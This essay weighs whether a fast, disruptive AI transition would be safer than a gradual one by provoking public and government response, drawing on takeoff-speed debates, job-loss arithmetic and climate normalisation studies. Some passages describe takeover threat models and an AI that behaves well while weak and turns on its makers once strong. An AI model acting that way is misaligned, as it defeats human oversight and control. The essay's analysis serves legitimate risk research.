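# Whether a Fast, Disruptive AI Transition Is Safer Than a Slow One Because It Provokes a Protective Response

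## The claim and its premises

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from assisting people to doing most of the economically and politically important work. Nobody knows how long it will take, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about how its speed would affect the danger. The usual view is that a slow transition is safer because people have more time to notice problems and fix them. A less familiar argument is that an abrupt transition is safer because it would provoke a protective response. Its proponents expect an abrupt transition to cause hardship that nobody could ignore, leading voters and governments to protect themselves, whereas a transition spread over many years might never give anyone a strong enough reason to act.

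Two hypothetical countries each have about 160 million jobs, roughly as many as the United States. In the first, AI removes a tenth of those jobs within a year, or about 1.3 million a month. Call centres, accounts departments and claims offices close, and by December almost everyone knows somebody who has lost a job. In the second, AI removes the same 16 million jobs over fifteen years, or about 89,000 a month. Ezra Klein (2026), in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, puts ordinary turnover in the United States at about 5 million hires and 5 million departures a month. The first country's losses would add about 27% to those departures and the second's less than 2%. Much of the slow loss would involve no dismissals, as when an insurer doesn't replace a clerk who retires, or a graduate sends out eighty applications and hears nothing.

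*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of economy-wide job displacement in payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily, which looks more like a slow transition than a fast one, though we can't predict the pace of later years from the first few.

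### Five things that "fast" can mean

People who call the AI transition fast might mean that powerful AI will arrive soon, which specialists call a short timeline. They might also mean that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, will be short once it begins. Others might mean that capability will jump from weak to strong with no systems in between, or that ordinary people will feel the effects within months. People also say "fast" when they mean that the effects will be very large, though large effects don't have to come quickly.

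Early arrival and a short takeoff are the easiest to separate, since either can happen without the other. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, suspects that many people who worry little about an AI catastrophe expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do) very soon, but expect it to take a very long time to transform the world. AGI in 2028 followed by thirty years of ordinary growth would be an early arrival with a long takeoff, while AGI in 2070 followed by vastly superhuman AI within a month would be a late arrival with a short one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has sorted the possibilities by short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes him as saying that many at OpenAI think the safest combination is short timelines with a slow takeoff.

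Cotra adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a mild version of it in mind, which makes the stretch from AGI to radical superintelligence look longer. Two forecasters could agree on every event of the next decade and still report different takeoff lengths because they measure from different starting points.

A short takeoff does not require a jump, either. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander makes the comparison to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but the slope is still dangerously steep. He was describing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In its central forecast, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another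 year, without a leap at any step. A long takeoff can also include a jump, for example if a new training method doubles what AI can do overnight and progress then stalls for a decade.

The pace of AI progress can differ from the pace at which people feel its effects. If AI diagnosis improved a little every year for ten years while a medical regulator forbade hospitals to rely on it, and the regulator then lifted the ban, radiologists could lose their jobs in one winter even though capability had risen smoothly. Regulatory delay can also hide a leap in capability. In a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, a fellow AI safety researcher who disagrees with him about takeoff, Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy accounted for the rest of the wait. A system that designed one in an hour would make almost no difference to a patient.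 Yudkowsky also doubted that public reactions scale smoothly with the size of events. He argued that nobody should count on a smaller version of the attacks of 11 September 2001 happening a year earlier, and that if there was one, the world plainly did not react with proportionate alarm.

The severity of a change is also separate from its speed. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) describes social change by its breadth (how many parts of life it touches) and its extremity (how large the change is), and treats the time it takes as a further question. Electricity changed nearly everything and nuclear weapons changed a few domains, mainly war, but neither fact shows how quickly the change came. A big, sudden shock differs from a small, slow one in both size and speed, so an observer who compares them may attribute an effect of size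 to speed. Klein's suggestion that a country might handle 80 million displaced workers better than 8 million is about size.

The two imagined countries have the same total loss for this reason, but they can't be alike in every other way. If each displaced worker needed a year to find another job, the first country would have about 16 million of them out of work at once at the end of its bad year, while the second would never have more than about 1.1 million. Abruptness makes the same total loss more painful at its peak, and the argument relies on that extra hardship to provoke the response, even though its proponents regret it.

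The argument relies on one of the five meanings, abrupt effects on society. The length of takeoff also matters because it determines how much time remains to act after people become alarmed. The argument would be strongest if fairly modest AI caused a sharp shock and a long takeoff followed. If the shock came in the middle of a takeoff lasting weeks, people would have hardly any time to act on their alarm.

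### Why "slow takeoff" is a disputed term

Researchers such as Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have compared the safety of takeoffs at different speeds, and newcomers to this literature are likely to misunderstand the word "slow". The best-known definition comes from a 2018 essay by Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the rate Christiano took as normal, doubling takes more than 23 years. A "slow" takeoff therefore includes a boom about six times as fast as ordinary growth, followed by even faster growth.

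Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. He meant sooner relative to superintelligence, since in a slow takeoff weaker systems are already transforming the economy before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He said that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, measured from the day he was writing, and that the two camps also disagree about when superintelligence becomes reachable. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

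Alexander used the term "slow takeoff" himself but came to think it was a misnomer, because on a chart of both curves the "slow" one is higher at every point. Yudkowsky would have the slow curve start to climb shortly before the fast one peaks and reach the top after it. The disagreement is partly about forecasts and partly about how to line up the curves in time. Some participants have proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Others would drop the labels and give a start point, an end point and a number of years, since one person may use "slow takeoff" to mean more than ten years and another to mean more than six months.

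Cotra describes a "slow" view on which AI automates scientific research in 2028 and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. On the rival "fast" view, AI improves itself beyond comprehension in months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. Most people would experience either as abrupt. Evidence that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one is therefore not yet evidence that the country with a fifteen-year transition is safer than the country with a one-year transition, because both sides in the takeoff debate may be talking about transitions shorter than fifteen years.

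### Two dangers and the point of no return

Hardship and loss of control are different dangers. Economic hardship means lost wages, failed businesses and towns without work. It can ruin lives, but a government that acts late can still pay benefits, and people who lose one job may find another. Permanent loss of human control means that AI systems, or whoever directs them, decide what happens from then on and nobody else can change it.

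Remedies for unemployment, such as longer unemployment insurance, also differ from remedies for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, such as safety testing, and neither of these measures addresses the other problem. A limit on how quickly companies may train or deploy new systems might help with both. A response to unemployment could also make the other danger worse, for example if a government tried to fund its benefits by winning the AI race.

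A point of no return is the moment after which no available response could restore human control or undo the harm. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this is the date that matters: the day people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argued that it may come years before anything resembling a takeover.

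Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a company has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, and it has made public debate so partisan that no government will take the risk seriously. He allowed that influence might also disappear gradually over several years.

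The example of AI spreading profitably through the economy supports the case for abruptness, because the chance to act disappears without any shock. The example of the confined superhuman AI weakens that case, because a country in that position could suffer the shock the argument predicts and respond with great energy when nothing it did could change the outcome.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define irreversibility more strictly. A change is practically irreversible if no group could reverse it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to do so. Their example is electricity. Abolishing it now would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. This dependence arose without anyone seizing power, and few would call it a catastrophe. A society could come to rely on AI in the same way, and whether that was also a loss of control would depend on who could still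 give the systems orders.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument needs each of the following.

1. Gradual change goes unanswered. If the effects of AI arrive over many years, people adjust to each step and never mount an adequate protective response, meaning collective action that lowers the danger or shields people from the harm.
2. People notice abrupt change and blame AI for it.
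3. Notice leads to action, such as laws, spending, or limits on what companies may build.
4. The action addresses the greater danger, permanent loss of human control, and is more than relief for the hardship.
5. The action comes before the point of no return.
6. The protection is worth the hardship that bought it.

People are more likely to notice a disaster than to blame AI for it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a pandemic that somebody starts with the help of AI. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza began, and a pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The best hope of tracing it might be the AI company's records of what users asked its model. Millions could die without anyone drawing a lesson about AI. The public can also blame AI for harm it did not cause. Klein notes that technology firms that attribute layoffs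 to AI may only be reversing earlier overhiring or telling investors what they want to hear.

The claim also requires that alarm lead to the right kind of action. Yudkowsky thought the COVID-19 pandemic gave little reason to expect this. The world was frightened, in a sense, but by his account rich countries did not hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses, and politicians never discussed much of what he thought the emergency called for.

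The protective response succeeds only if premises 2 to 5 all hold, so even if each premise is likely, the response may still be more likely to fail than succeed. If, for illustration, each of the four had an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it held, all four would hold about 41% of the time.

A weak chain of premises doesn't refute the argument, though, because its proponents need to show only that an abrupt transition would be safer than a gradual one, not that it would be safe. Each premise therefore has to hold better for an abrupt transition than for a gradual one. Suppose an abrupt transition had a 50% chance of producing an adequate response in time. If a gradual one had no chance, speed would add 50 percentage points. If fifteen years of small laws and court cases gave the gradual one a 30% chance, speed would add 20, and the extra hardship and any extra danger it brought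 would have to be weighed against that gain.

The comparison is closer than the two stories suggest. In the one-year country, the layoffs and the new software arrive together, so people will probably connect them unless a recession starts in the same year. In the fifteen-year country, economists have time to separate AI from other causes, as Brynjolfsson and his colleagues are trying to do with payroll data. A frightened legislature may pass a law in weeks, but its members will know less about what they are regulating than they would after ten years of hearings. A sudden shock has no obvious advantage against the greater danger, because mass unemployment draws attention to unemployment however quickly it comes. A faster transition may also bring the point of no return closer, in which case an earlier shock may leave the country no better off. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise a further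 problem for the argument, which is that radical change could come without any lesser change beforehand to serve as a warning.

### Predicting a shock, hoping for one, causing one

A person can believe that a shock would help without wanting it. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes roughly this position. It answers the question *Will there be warning shots?* with "maybe", and urges people who would like to use one to prepare now. (A warning shot is an event short of irreversible catastrophe that people take as evidence of a greater danger to come.) It draws a comparison with Apollo 1, a spacecraft whose crew died in a fire. The fire was useful because NASA's engineers already understood most of the machine and were close enough to having a working rocket to find out exactly what had gone wrong. Six of the seven Apollo craft later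 sent to land on the moon did so.

Some people go further and hope for a shock. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, rejects this hope in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. People on her own side have told her many times that they just have to hope for warning shots. She finds this callous, since disasters are what she is trying to prevent, and she doubts that one would bring the easy support they imagine. A reader who agreed with much of this suggested in reply that campaigners hope instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when politicians and the public are unusually attentive for whatever reason. That removes the wish for harm, along with most of what is distinctive about the argument for abruptness, because a window could open without any hardship. Hope can also distort prediction. Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that people enjoy imagining a big event that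 proves them right and puts all their favourite policies on the table.

The six premises could all be true without justifying a deliberate attempt to cause a shock, because whoever caused the hardship would be responsible for it. This applies to milder attempts than sabotage, too. A company might release a disruptive product early to alert people, or a campaigner might oppose unemployment relief so that the public feels the hardship. It is also doubtful how much anyone can control the pace. One reader of the post on short timelines and slow takeoff objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that no company can simply choose it. A staged shock might also defeat its purpose, because premise 2 requires the public to blame AI, and people who learned of the staging would blame whoever was behind it.

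## The case that a slow transition is safer

In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at the University of Oxford, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give three reasons for preferring a slow takeoff. They call a takeoff slow if it lasts years or decades, and fast if it lasts months, weeks or days.

Their first reason is that safety researchers don't yet know what form the dangerous systems will take, so some of today's work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have a period when they could see much more clearly what they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.

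The second reason is that a slow transition gives worry about AI time to spread to everybody else. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that as AI improves over several years, safety work will come to have at least as much support as work on climate change, because people would see the problem as imminent. This could produce hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Some of it would suffer from haste, since ten thousand people working for a year can't always replace a hundred people working for a century. They think the quantity would make up for this. A slower takeoff also leaves more time for discoveries that depend on earlier ones.

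Cotton-Barratt and Ord's third reason is that a slow takeoff would probably keep any single group from getting far ahead. The company that built the first human-level AI would probably license copies of it, and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure that this is good overall, but it would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now. The world would also depend less on any one system, which matters if an AI might behave well while it is weak and act against its makers once it is strong.

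The second reason contradicts the case for abruptness. Cotton-Barratt and Ord predict that the public will respond more in a slow takeoff, while the case for abruptness assumes that slow change provokes hardly any response. The two claims may rest on different comparisons, though. The public can't respond to a takeoff that lasts two weeks, so a slow one would necessarily draw more response. A year of mass layoffs followed by a ten-year takeoff would count as slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. Their prediction also depends on people feeling that the danger is close. People might feel that throughout a five-year takeoff but never during a forty-year one, in which case the best speed would be somewhere in the middle.

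They offer no evidence for the prediction beyond saying that it is easy to imagine. Their comparison with climate change is also ambiguous. Action on climate change gained a lot of support without a single great shock, but that support came late. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, lists climate change alongside antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing as problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled decades ago.

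Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they can, but aim today's safety research at a fast one, because a fast takeoff would leave little time for further work and make earlier work more valuable. They also suggest that a slower takeoff might be reason enough to prefer an AI modelled on the brain, even though it would be harder to understand and control than one with a clear design. An AI that is hard to understand may also be slow to improve itself.

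### Why hurrying might slow the takeoff

A person who wants a slow takeoff might still want powerful AI to arrive soon, as Altman does. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind this view, which its two writers, both outsiders, didn't fully accept. They concede that a late arrival followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, if anyone could arrange it, but they argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer the world waits to build powerful AI.

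One reason is that coordination gets harder over time. When the post appeared, only a handful of companies could build the most advanced models, all of them Western and most of them openly worried about the risks. Those companies could agree to slow down more easily than a larger and more varied group could later.

The other reason is computing power. Suppose governments ban the training of larger models for two years, while chip factories keep working and investors keep paying. Davidson cites an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If a leading company's computing power kept growing at that rate during the ban, its first model after the ban could use 16 times as much as its last one before it, so several steps of progress would come at once. Specialists call the unused capacity a compute overhang,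 and it is the main reason to fear that a delay could make the takeoff more abrupt.

The size of the overhang depends on whether unused chips would pile up. Companies with no new models to sell might buy fewer chips. One reader of the post pointed out that chip manufacture relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so governments could slow hardware as well as software.

The argument also depends on time during takeoff being worth more than time before it. During a slow takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Governments usually regulate things that already exist, and by then powerful AI would exist. Ordinary people could get used to AI before it became stronger. Giving up a year before takeoff might then be worth it for a few extra months during it.

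Nobody knows how many months a pause now would lose later. One reader estimated that a pause which gained six months at today's level of AI would lose three months at a more advanced level. The pause would then be worthwhile unless the later months were more than twice as valuable. Another reader thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research, in which case the pause would not be worthwhile.

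People who argue that a slow transition is safer, like those who argue for an abrupt one, expect the public to respond more to experience than to forecasts. In a slow transition, the public would get that experience a little at a time, as companies release one product after another.

The main objection, raised earlier, is that no company can simply choose the speed of takeoff. Companies have more control over when powerful AI arrives, mostly because they can make it arrive sooner. A company that hurries therefore gives up time the world would have had, in return for a slower takeoff that may not happen.

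A commenter on the post gave illustrative odds for this gamble. In a world where a fast takeoff is possible and AI is hard to make safe, hurrying reduces humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In a world where overhangs matter a lot and safety is only tricky, hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance is 25% with hurrying and 3% without. That advantage depends on the jump from 5% to 50%, for which the commenter gave no evidence. Hurrying would be the worse choice if it added less than one percentage point in the second world.

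The premise about coordination also holds less well now than when the post was written. By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, had written that adversaries, especially nation-states, could match the most advanced AI within months. This fits the post's prediction that the field would become more crowded, but it means much of the opportunity for easy coordination has already gone.

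### How much time a response needs

A simpler argument for slowness is that people need time to react. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, here the risk of humanity's destruction) illustrates this with a car. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before touching the brake, and even perfect brakes would not shorten that distance.

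The argument is that AI may change technology and society very rapidly, and that faster change gives people less control because they need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If change were fast enough, they would have no meaningful influence over events, and a future they had no part in choosing would probably be bad for them.

Institutions need a minimum amount of time to notice a problem, decide what to do about it and act. Suppose a law takes two years to get from the first alarm to the first inspection, while AI capability doubles every four months. Capability would double six times in that period, a 64-fold increase. If, at the first alarm, AI could do tasks that take a skilled person one working day, by the first inspection it could do tasks that take 64 working days, or about three months.

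A doubling time of four months is close to recent measurements. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that the length of task AI completes half the time has doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of cyber tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. At a doubling time of 89 days, task length would increase nearly 300-fold in two years. If it doubled only once a year, the same law would apply to AI that could do four-day tasks.

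These figures don't mean that AI would be 64 times as dangerous, because task length is only one measure of capability. A sensible legislature could write rules that cover both present and future systems. But writing good tests for future systems in advance would be harder, because nobody would know exactly what to test for.

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate how much a shock would have to speed up society's response. Suppose capability doubles every year in a gradual transition and every four months in an abrupt one. If society takes two years to respond to the gradual transition, capability doubles twice in that time. To respond within two doublings in the abrupt transition, society would have to act in eight months, which is three times as fast. Fear can speed up a vote, but it would probably do less to speed up training inspectors, designing reliable tests or negotiating with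 a rival country.

Of the cases considered so far, the most favourable to a fast transition is one in which businesses suddenly adopt AI they already have. Capability might still double only once a year, and every month that fear cut from the response time would be a gain. The reaction-time argument therefore counts strongly against rapid gains in capability and much less against rapid layoffs.

AI Impacts also lists several objections. AI could help people detect dangers and respond to them, so reaction times might shrink as events speed up. It isn't clear that deliberate steering has much effect on whether civilisations survive, and the argument would also seem to count against many other technologies that turned out to be tolerable. The first objection seems the strongest. An AI system could read ten thousand incident reports overnight and draft a bill by morning, but legislators would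 still have to understand the bill and trust the system that wrote it.

### What acceleration could cost

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI systems would become good enough at AI research for progress to accelerate without more researchers or computing power. By their rough estimate, this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

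Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point Anthropic's models gained recently raised its engineers' productivity by about 9%. The engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the models gained 16 points, and sixteen successive increases of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably below 9%. They also think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

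They discuss what such an acceleration might do to society more briefly and tentatively than they present their mathematics. A faster transition may do more harm, as some economists say happened when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures might fall behind. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, would become more dangerous because people would have less time to put technical and social safeguards in place.

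Cunningham and colleagues also warn that rapid change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. This is a problem for the case for abruptness, because in an emergency the protective response would mostly come from those same elites. A frightened public might give a government sweeping control over AI and later find that the government had used that control to protect itself. Rapid change could also give companies more power, since a small lead in technical skill might turn into a very large one.

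The public might not notice the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to come first in narrow fields where computers can easily check the answers, such as software and mathematics, while messier work changes slowly. Most people could keep their jobs while AI improved rapidly inside a few companies. Society would then face the dangers of a fast takeoff without the hardship that was supposed to alert it.

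Davidson raised a related problem in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. Companies can roughly estimate how much computing power their rivals have, but they can't easily see improvements in software. He thought that AI able to do all the work of AI researchers might make software progress ten times faster. By his figures, a year of this would make AI training about 10,000 times more efficient. A company that suspected its rival of doing this might abandon its own precautions, and the public would know less than either company.

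Davidson argued that superintelligence could destabilise society even if its makers kept it under control, because institutions would have no way of dealing with developments such as extraordinarily persuasive AI. He said a private company should not decide whether the world goes through this transition in one year or in ten. He wanted companies to say publicly how fast they could safely go, and to pause if AI doubled the pace of software progress before they had protections such as outside oversight and strong security.

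There is some evidence that people resist AI even without a catastrophe. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. This modestly supports Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expectation that concern will spread as AI develops. But people can object to a data centre for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI, and stopping a project in one town may only move it to another.

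### Whether slow adoption leaves room to adapt

A society might have plenty of time to adapt even if AI capability rises quickly, as long as people adopt it slowly. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Kapoor, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. Their newsletter of the same name explains that companies have to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Better AI does little to speed up the changes to organisations and laws. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems this causes.

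On this view, the benefits and dangers of AI come from its deployment, so people have many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. A hospital can refuse a diagnostic system, a regulator can restrict it, and an insurer can charge more to cover it. The pace of research matters less because so much has to happen afterwards. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that AI feels faster than earlier technologies partly because new versions reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

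The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace, and that we can learn little about them from cautious hospitals. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without going through their institutions. AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures are now old and measure different things. A doctor who once asked ChatGPT about a drug dose would count towards the first but might not towards the second.

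The deeper disagreement is about AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that present estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter. The users that matter most are AI companies, followed by government and the armed forces; hospitals and factories matter very little. An AI company can use its newest model for research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for a licensing board or a retraining programme. The group agrees that progress would be continuous, but expects it to become very fast.

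AI as Normal Technology argues that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are largely outside the AI, where better technical design can't remove them. It acknowledges in a footnote that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this process can't yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger, which leaves the question open.

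Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual job losses, because those depend on what employers do. It is a weaker reason to expect people to keep control of AI, because a dangerous system could emerge inside a company before the wider economy had adopted anything like it. It also offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, so on misuse they rely instead on resilience, meaning defences spread across society.

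Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build defences against AI harms through ordinary lawmaking than through emergency measures. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, places the burden on those who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They warn that governments which neglect resilience may have to resort to such interventions later, and that these will be more burdensome and less effective. If they are right, a sudden shock could produce a larger but worse response. But they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, and people who think a fast transition is safer would say that this is what happens when nothing forces a government to act.

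## Whether gradual change goes unanswered

People who think a gradual AI transition would provoke no response often compare society to a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in slowly warming water until it cooks. Some modern biologists say both halves of this story are false. A frog dropped into boiling water will die. Frogs control their temperature by moving around, so one in slowly warming water will leave. On this account, frogs do better with gradual change. Some nineteenth-century experiments did seem to support the claim that frogs stay in warming water, as long as the heating was slow enough.

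People may still fail to respond to gradual change, like the frog in the story. Some of the best evidence comes from research on climate change, which most people experience as a slow change in the weather.

### How quickly people get used to change

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how long people keep talking about unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They considered a temperature unusual if it differed from that county's average for the same week in the 1980s. Temperatures had changed more in some counties than in others since then, so the researchers could compare people who were new to unusual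 temperatures with people who had lived with them for years.

People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded as the unusual weather recurred year after year. A cold-season week 3°C colder than the old average drew no extra tweets once a county had had such weather for more than five years in a row. The effect faded even faster for humid heat, though that estimate is less precise. These results suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and that the most recent of those years matter most.

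People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying an air conditioner. To check this, Moore and colleagues used software to score the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, and still did so after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on temperatures that still made them unhappy. This is a clear case of normalisation, in which people come to treat a changed situation as ordinary.

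The researchers then applied their result to climate projections for a future with high emissions. The United States would become much hotter this century than it was from 1981 to 2010. But a typical year would be only slightly warmer than people expected from recent experience, and about a quarter of years would be cooler than expected.

The same rule can be applied to the two imagined countries that each lose 16 million jobs to AI, although nobody has shown that people judge employment the way they judge the weather. Suppose people compare the number of jobs with the number about four years earlier. In the country that loses the jobs over fifteen years, the loss would never look larger than about 4.3 million, while people in the country that loses them in one year would at first notice all 16 million. If their baseline covered the period from two to eight years earlier, that loss would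 start to seem normal after two years and completely normal after eight. A shock would therefore give campaigners a few years of unusual attention and then leave them in much the same position as campaigners in the slower country.

Tweeting about the weather is also very different from demanding a new law. Moore and colleagues found some preliminary evidence that recent temperatures affect belief in climate change, but they say the link to support for climate policy needs more research. They also suggest that people may get used to floods, storms and wildfires less easily than to higher average temperatures. This would support the case for abruptness, since the closure of a town's largest employer is more like a flood than a rise in average temperature.

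However, a striking event doesn't always change what people believe about its cause. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* compares 1,605 survey responses with local weather records. People who had experienced more record-breaking hot days in 2022 were more likely to say that daytime heat had been worse than in earlier years. But the analysis found no significant effect on their belief in climate change. People could likewise notice a wave of layoffs without changing their minds about AI.

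### Making a gradual change look sudden

How people learn about a gradual change also affects how serious they think it is. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2025), told 799 people about a fictional town known for cold winters and skating on the local lake. About half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over eighty years. The others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

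Participants who saw the lake's record gave the impact of climate change an average rating of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 among those who saw the temperatures. The first group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though they hadn't seen any temperatures. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiment, when they drew a trend line on the temperature graph, and when they used records from five real lakes.

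In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people whether they could see a sudden shift in the data. Neither graph contained one, but 73% of those who saw the lake's record said there was one, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures. People who thought they had seen a sudden shift tended to rate the impact of climate change higher.

This illusion has a statistical explanation. Suppose the chance that a lake freezes falls steadily from 95% to 5% over ten winters. The most likely record is five winters with ice followed by five without, which looks like a sudden break. In a temperature record, the same steady change is easier to mistake for ordinary year-to-year variation. Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate, for each year, the probability that the pattern had changed then. Its estimates also showed sharper breaks in the lake records than in the temperature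 records, so the mistake isn't unique to people.

A gradual transition might attract more attention if people described it differently. A newspaper could report that graduate hiring had fallen by 4%, or that the town's largest employer had hired no graduates for the first time in fifty years. Both reports could be accurate, but the second would probably cause more alarm. Campaigners who publicize facts like the second might therefore provoke some of the protective response that a sudden shock would, without a shock occurring.

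The benefit may be small, though. The difference in the main experiment was less than one point on a ten-point scale, and participants spent only about two minutes looking at a graph and answering questions. Nobody measured whether they did anything afterwards. Some may have reacted to the thought of losing the ice skating, although the researchers found that this mattered less when the trend was clear. Liu and colleagues write that they, like many other scientists, had long hoped a devastating flood or heat wave would finally make governments act decisively. They think the response so far has been inadequate, which is a reason to doubt that sudden events work much better than graphs.

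### Harms too mild to treat

People may notice a harm and still do nothing because it is mild. Futility Closet's *The Region Beta Paradox* (2023) illustrates this with a person who walks at 3 miles an hour to places within a mile of home and cycles at 15 miles an hour to anywhere farther away. Walking nine-tenths of a mile takes 18 minutes, while cycling two miles takes only 8. The person reaches the farther place sooner because the longer distance made them cycle.

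Psychologists call the corresponding effect in how people respond to harm the "region-beta paradox." *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad* (Gilbert, Lieberman and colleagues, 2004) argued that intense distress triggers psychological processes that reduce it, whereas mild distress may not trigger them and so can last longer. In one study, participants expected their dislike of a person to last longer if that person hurt them a lot than if the person hurt them a little, but the opposite happened. In another, participants' dislike lasted longer when someone had badly hurt a third person than when someone had badly hurt the participants themselves.

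A minor injury can also outlast a serious one because it goes untreated. Psyche's *Why small annoyances can harm us more than big disruptions* compares a shattered knee with a bruised one. A person with a shattered knee has surgery and physical therapy and may be running again fairly soon, while a person with a bruised knee may ignore it and limp for years.

A government could behave like the person with the bruised knee, treating the loss of a tenth of all jobs in one year as an emergency but ignoring losses of less than 1% a year, even if they eventually added up to the same total. But the experiments measured how long people's feelings lasted, and people can feel better without fixing the problem. A worker can stop resenting an employer who hasn't changed, for example. If a severe shock made people quicker to accept what had happened, it could even weaken the protective response.

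The paradox also depends on how severe a harm is, while the case for abruptness depends on how fast it arrives. A slow harm will eventually become severe, and people who kept track of the total would then respond. So the paradox supports premise 1, that gradual change goes unanswered, only if people judge each new loss against a baseline that already includes earlier losses. Moore and colleagues' result makes this plausible, but it is about temperatures, not jobs.

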